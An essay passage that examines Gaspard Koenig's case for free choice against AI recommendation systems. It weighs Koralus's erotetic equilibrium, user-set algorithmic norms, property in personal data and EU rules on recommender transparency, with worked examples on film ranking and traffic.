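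He objects to personalisation, which Sunstein regards as the great advantage of AI. If one person sees a sugar warning and their neighbour does not, the two have no shared experience of the policy and will find it hard to criticise it together. Koralus also asks who would buy an assistant that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked. Such a product makes sense only if somebody other than the user controls it.

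His alternative is an AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor. Suppose a student defines knowledge as a true belief that one has good reason to hold. The tutor describes someone who looks at a stopped watch that shows noon when it happens to be noon. This person has a true belief about the time and good reason to hold it, but most students agree that the person doesn't know the time, so they revise the definition. The tutor prompts the revision, but the students make it for their own reasons.

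Koralus generalises this into what he calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would stand by it whatever relevant questions came up. His example is a hungry customer who usually orders fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant and would defend that choice on reflection. One day the delivery app shows a large banner about the day's most popular dishes. The customer is in a hurry, feels a pang of fear at missing out, and orders something else for a reason they would not defend, even though nobody has lied to them or removed an option.

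Koenig could use this as a test for *arbitre libre*. The banner interfered with the customer's deliberation because the customer would not stand by the resulting choice after questioning it, whereas the tutor's story about the watch helped the students deliberate.

Under this proposal, whoever selects the questions can steer the answers, and Koralus admits that a sophist can look much like a philosopher. He therefore wants a system that is built to aim at truth and that the user owns and controls. The school chatbot that gave hints instead of answers suggests that the general approach can work, but it was used for mathematics lessons, and people rarely want to be taught when they are making everyday choices such as what to have for dinner. Koralus doesn't expect them to examine every choice. He compares a well-organised life to a carefully stocked fridge, where whatever people grab in a hurry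 is something they would approve of later.

### Choosing to delegate

A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate is exercising their freedom. The same could be true of someone who decides they have better things to think about than traffic and lets an app pick the road. If handing over a decision can itself be an act of *arbitre libre*, Koenig seems to have no grounds for complaint.

Koenig can accept most of this, since he happily uses AI to identify plants. His complaint is about the terms on which people delegate. A surgical patient agrees to a particular operation after an explanation, can ask for a second opinion, and has a surgeon who must act in the patient's interest and may have to answer to a court. Someone who opens a streaming app has usually not decided to delegate their evening, and the company may aim to keep them watching. An honest Choice Engine could meet much the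 same conditions as the surgeon.

The hard case is a person who knowingly delegates almost every decision. Mill thought that people could not sell themselves into slavery, because freedom does not include the freedom to give it up. But using an app is not slavery if the user can delete it and can still judge whether to do so. Tocqueville remarked that citizens console themselves for having guardians with the thought that they chose those guardians themselves. Koenig could add that people may choose each small convenience without choosing the life that results.

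If somebody really has chosen that life knowingly, though, a liberal has to let them live it. Koenig can tell them they are making a mistake, but he can't say that anyone has wronged them. He seems content with this role, and told Napreenko that he has to offer guidance but that it is not his concern whether people follow it. He recommends a "2.0 Stoicism", which in his case means disabling notifications and switching off his phone while he writes in the mornings.

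Relying on self-discipline will mostly help people who already have it. The Cosmos Institute expects people with strong habits of deliberation to use Choice Engines as tools, and others to give up their judgement. Koenig has a similar fear about children who have had smartphones and unrestricted video games from an early age, which is partly why he wants legal limits for them.

### Influences nobody can avoid

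Sunstein, in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, argues that it is pointless to object to nudging in general, because customs, markets and the weather nudge people too, not only governments and companies. If he is right, nobody has ever made a choice entirely free of influence, so *arbitre libre* can't mean the absence of influence.

Koralus thinks Sunstein has stretched the idea of choice architecture too far. Sunstein has counted a romantic moon as an example, which Koralus compares to describing uncharted rainforest as garden architecture. He also points out that the wording of a choice often makes little difference. For example, experienced traders are less prone to overvalue things just because they own them. An employer can avoid a pension default by requiring everyone to say yes or no, although it could not sensibly do this for every decision. And even if some influence is unavoidable,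 that doesn't entitle anyone to add more.

Koenig's best answer is to ask what kind of influence acts on a choice, rather than whether the choice is free of influence. Rain may drive people into a café, but it has no purpose and doesn't adapt if they walk past. A company can design a recommender to sell them something and to adapt when they ignore it. A friend may also want to change someone's mind, but usually gives reasons that the other person can dispute. On this view *arbitre libre* is a matter of degree, and people have more of it when they can see who is trying to influence them and argue back.

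Koenig's own habits fit this more modest idea. Before he goes somewhere unfamiliar, he studies the route on Google Maps and tries to memorise it, then travels with geolocation switched off. Google's map still influences him, but he has to find the way himself.

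## Could users set the norms their algorithms follow?

Koenig's remedy is to let each person set the norms an algorithm must follow when dealing with them, even if this makes the system less efficient. He presents the idea in the book's last chapter, "Prime Directive", and this account of it is second-hand, from Enjalbert's review. People would decide which parts of their lives AI operates in and which ethical principles guide it there. Enjalbert's examples include a driver who takes a detour instead of the algorithm's optimised route and a reader who draws up the list of books on which a shop bases its suggestions.

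Enjalbert traces the underlying view of freedom to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist. He quotes Koenig as saying that we master the process that precedes the choice. The driver settles beforehand what counts as a good route and doesn't have to approve every turn. Nobody could deliberate about every song and street, so this makes the proposal less exhausting than it first sounds.

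Koenig acknowledged to Napreenko that his proposals would reduce efficiency, but said they would not reduce competition. In his view, competition made industrial firms more efficient, but AI works best when one company pools everybody's data, which is why China builds enormous monopolies. People will therefore have to decide whether they value efficiency or freedom more.

### An example with two films

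The following hypothetical example is not Koenig's. A subscriber to a film service sets the norm "suggest films unlike the ones I usually watch". The software scores each film on how likely the subscriber is to watch it and, separately, on how well it fits the norm.

| | Predicted viewing | Fit with the norm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Film B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

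If the service ranks by predicted viewing alone, film A comes first. If it gives the two scores equal weight, film B comes first, by 0.65 to 0.55. Film B leads whenever the norm counts for more than 40% of the total. Putting film B first reduces efficiency, because users are much less likely to watch it than film A.

A weight doesn't guarantee that the service respects the norm, though. Suppose film C scores 1.0 on predicted viewing and 0.35 on the norm. Its average is 0.675, so it beats film B even though it is much like what the subscriber always watches. A minimum score of 0.5 on the norm would exclude it, however high its predicted viewing score. Koenig wants norms that an algorithm must respect, and a minimum fits that better than a weight.

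Somebody also has to give film B its score of 0.8. If the company sets the scores, it can inflate those of films it wants to promote, and the subscriber will have trouble noticing. Koenig complains about Google's secrecy and thinks people have a right to know what goes on inside a company that supplies their search results. Without such a right, a user can set a norm but can't tell whether the software follows it.

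### Property in personal data

For users to set these norms, Koenig thinks the law must give them property in their personal data, meaning the right to own, withhold or sell the data they generate. In his introduction to *My data are mine* (2018), a GenerationLibre report by Léger, Landreau and colleagues, he compares personal data to a common pasture that companies overgraze, and considers three ways to manage it. The state could nationalise the data, but he thinks this would give the state far too much control. It could regulate companies and grant users rights, as the EU does, but he expects this to produce endless litigation and no payment. He prefers the third option, which is to make each person the owner of their data. In GenerationLibre's *Mes data sont à moi* (2018), he says that users could then either keep their data and pay for access to a platform, or sell it to Facebook at a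 market price.

The economist Jean Tirole points out that platforms already pay for data by providing free services. Koenig replies that the bargain is one-sided and that hardly anyone knows what they have agreed to. He cites a Carnegie Mellon University study in which the average American accepts nearly 1,500 sets of terms and conditions a year, which would take 76 days to read. The video game retailer GameStation once added a clause to its terms surrendering the customer's eternal soul, and 700 people accepted it in a day.

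This is a good argument against treating a click as consent, but it also counts against Koenig's solution, because people who don't read terms of use won't read a contract of sale either. Léger and colleagues suggest that intermediaries could negotiate for users, and that "smart contracts", programs that carry out agreed terms automatically, could handle the transactions. Intermediaries would help, because a single user has almost no bargaining power. A recommender system trained on millions of people hardly needs any one person's history.

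The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected property rights over personal data in a 2014 report because they would abandon the logic of protecting the individual. Koenig thinks this reflects the familiar legal principle that people are not for sale, extended to the data that comes from them. He gives four replies to this argument.

- Companies already make huge profits from the data, so it is only fair that users receive a share.
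- Ownership is mainly a means of control, and includes the right to refuse to sell. As he puts it, "We can only truly choose to give what we own."
- A mature society should trust citizens to use their data intelligently instead of supervising them.
- People own themselves, an idea he takes from the English philosopher John Locke.

The second reply is the best because it connects property with choice and doesn't depend on anybody getting rich. The third is awkward for Koenig because he wants the state to trust people's judgement about their data, yet fears that the companies buying that data are weakening their judgement.

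The fourth reply conflicts with his argument, in the same introduction, that the moral debate is unnecessary because data is separate from the person, just as an idea can be intellectual property even though somebody thought of it. If data is separate from the person, owning oneself doesn't show that one owns one's data, but if it is part of the person, the Conseil d'État's objection applies again. Locke's theory doesn't help much either, because he based property in things on labour, while the GenerationLibre report holds that people produce data without effort.

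Much personal data also concerns more than one person. A message has a sender and a recipient, and a genetic test reveals something about the customer's siblings. If one person sells the shared data, another's refusal to sell it has little effect.

Meta has tried a version of the choice Koenig described. In November 2023 it began offering Europeans ad-free Facebook and Instagram for a monthly fee, while those who didn't pay had to accept personalised advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for not giving users an option that relied on less of their data. Koenig could object that Meta set the terms by itself and paid nobody. But the case shows how easily "pay or sell" can limit privacy to people with spare money.

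GenerationLibre has continued to promote the proposal. Its report *Aux data, citoyens !* (2019) developed two models, one based on contracts and the other on property, partly to increase competition in a market that a few companies dominate. Syntec Numérique, a French trade association for digital companies, supported the report's publication but did not endorse its conclusions. In May 2026 Génération Libre (2026) called again for a property right in the Civil Code, this time in response to data leaks. The French data protection authority now receives 24 notifications of leaks a day. Grégory Lenne, who wrote the new paper, wants victims to receive compensation directly, since fines go to the state. That is a sensible aim, but it concerns security, and a company that never leaked any data could still use it to steer people.

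Property is therefore a rather indirect way for users to set norms. An owner could agree to sell only if the company followed a certain norm, but the company could turn the offer down. A legislature could instead require companies to follow users' norms without creating any property rights.

### Wandering, age limits and habits

According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the book also defends a right to wander (*droit à l'errance*), along with rights to live on the margins and to dissent, and calls for a European manifesto to protect them. The right to wander is vague as a legal right, but it makes most sense as a rule that nobody may force people to follow a recommendation or penalise them for ignoring it. In his 2018 introduction, Koenig feared that governments would make smart meters, connected GPS systems and health bracelets compulsory for the public good. A right to wander would give people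 grounds to refuse. It would help much less against streaming services, which already let users ignore recommendations but rely on them not bothering to.

Koenig treats children differently. He has proposed banning social networks for under-16s, and he told Napreenko with some approval that Chinese children may use TikTok for only an hour a day. Such limits depart from liberalism less than they seem to, because Mill also confined his principle of liberty to adults, and people can't set sensible norms for an algorithm before they have learned to judge for themselves. Australia has required the large platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts since December 2025. But a platform can exclude children only by checking everybody's age, which is a problem for Koenig because he values anonymity online.

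For adults, Koenig mostly recommends good habits, like his own with notifications and maps, and suggests anonymising searches so that past queries don't shape the results. He learned some of this by giving up social networks for two months, which he described in 2018 in *Pourquoi il faut fuir Twitter et Facebook*. At first his thumb trembled over the app and he often nearly relapsed, but after a few weeks he could read for hours again. He then closed his Facebook account and left his Twitter account dormant.

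### Would it work?

Most people would probably never set a norm. Research has found defaults to be among the more effective nudges, and Enjalbert notes that people would need time, money and skill to keep making such choices. If only a few enthusiasts set norms, everyone else would still get a feed that maximises viewing time.

Companies could instead require an answer before people start using a service. Apple did something similar in 2021, when it made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, and Meta told investors in early 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion that year. So people do express a preference when asked a clear question. But this was a yes-or-no question. If every service required a detailed questionnaire, people would soon click through them as they do cookie notices, which Koenig says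 people accept by the dozen every day.

It would help if users could adopt norms that others had written. A subscriber might borrow those of a film critic, a library or a friend with good taste. This is still delegation, but the user chooses whom to trust, and the critic gains nothing from keeping the user watching longer.

People may also write their norms under the very influence those norms are meant to resist. Possati quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that machines inevitably change human preferences because they change human experience. Someone who has spent five years watching the crime series that a service recommended may well ask for more crime series. Koenig's experience supports this. He realized only after he stopped using Twitter how much he had been writing for 20,000 followers who wanted firm opinions rather than doubts.

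User-set norms can still be useful despite this, since no preference is free of influence. But it suggests that people should set their norms away from the app and review them occasionally, perhaps after a break. They could also ask whether they would stand by a norm on reflection, as Koralus recommends for judgements in general.

Some systems depend on users sharing an objective. In L'Humanité's traffic example, the average journey takes 45 minutes if half of the thousand drivers stay off the narrow street. Suppose 100 of the 500 diverted drivers set the norm "always give me my fastest route" and return to the narrow street. If the journey time there rises in proportion to the traffic, it goes from 30 minutes to 36. The 100 cut their journeys from 60 minutes to 36, the 500 who were already there lose six minutes each, and the average rises only to 45.6 minutes. If all 500 diverted drivers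 do the same, everyone's journey takes an hour again.

A traffic system can therefore tolerate some dissent, but not a general refusal. Koenig's favourite case, a driver who prefers a long detour, causes no trouble because it leaves more room for other drivers. Selfish norms are the ones that cause trouble, and a city would have good reason to limit them on its busiest roads.

Providers are likely to resist harder than users. *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, Behavioral Scientist's interview with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, puts advertising's share of Meta's revenue at 97%. A company like that loses money whenever users log off and go to bed early because of a norm they set. A subscription service has less to fear, because it earns the same from film B as from film A provided the customer doesn't cancel. Gigerenzer imagines a coffeehouse that serves free coffee until all its competitors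 go bankrupt, and a social network that charged users in return for following their norms would face similar competition from free networks. In 2018 Koenig was still waiting for some Silicon Valley genius to invent a non-addictive algorithm and a business model without advertising, but legislation seems more likely to work.

### What users can already control

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, comes closest to making this a legal right. Under Article 27, online platforms must explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. If there are several options, platforms must let users switch between them easily and at any time. Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each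 recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling.

This lets people turn personalisation off, but not redirect it. A list ordered by date or popularity doesn't help someone who wants unfamiliar films. Article 27 requires a platform to disclose any options that exist, but not to create them. The Act covers platforms that distribute what their users post, so these rules don't apply to a service that streams films it has licensed.

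Even the right to switch off profiling has needed a court to enforce it. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but it was hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed when people closed and reopened them. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let users in the Netherlands make a lasting choice, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. Meta said it would appeal. The ruling matters for Koenig's proposal because norms set by users would have little effect if apps kept resetting them.

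Bluesky, a social network that resembles the old Twitter, comes closer to what Koenig has in mind. Since 2023 it has let outsiders build feeds with their own ranking rules, and users can subscribe to several. A feed might show only posts about birds, or favour people who rarely post. This largely solves the problem of who calculates the 0.8, since users can choose someone other than the company to do it. Most people will still pick from feeds that others have made, and a feed's creator can change its rules without asking them.

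Instagram has taken a more limited step. In December 2025 it introduced a control for Reels, its short videos, starting in the United States. Users can see the topics the software has inferred they like and ask for more or less of each. But somebody who asks for less football and more cookery changes only the subject of the videos. The system can still choose the cookery videos that will hold their attention longest. The list also starts from what users have already watched, so it encourages them to adjust old habits rather than think afresh about what they want.

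Chatbots make it much easier to state a norm, because people can do it in ordinary language. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI announced a reorganised Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. Under it, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of that, within firm limits that the company sets. A user could therefore ask for three options with no recommendation, or for questions instead of answers, and expect the model to comply.

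Some limits are reasonable, since nobody should be able to set a norm that helps them hurt others. But OpenAI wrote the Model Spec and can rewrite it, whereas Koenig wants norms that the provider has to follow. An instruction to a chatbot also has no effect on a feed that another company ranks. A chatbot could in principle reorder a streaming service's catalogue by the subscriber's own norm, but it would need access to the catalogue and the subscriber's viewing history. Portability, the technical condition in Enjalbert's account, would matter more here than ownership.
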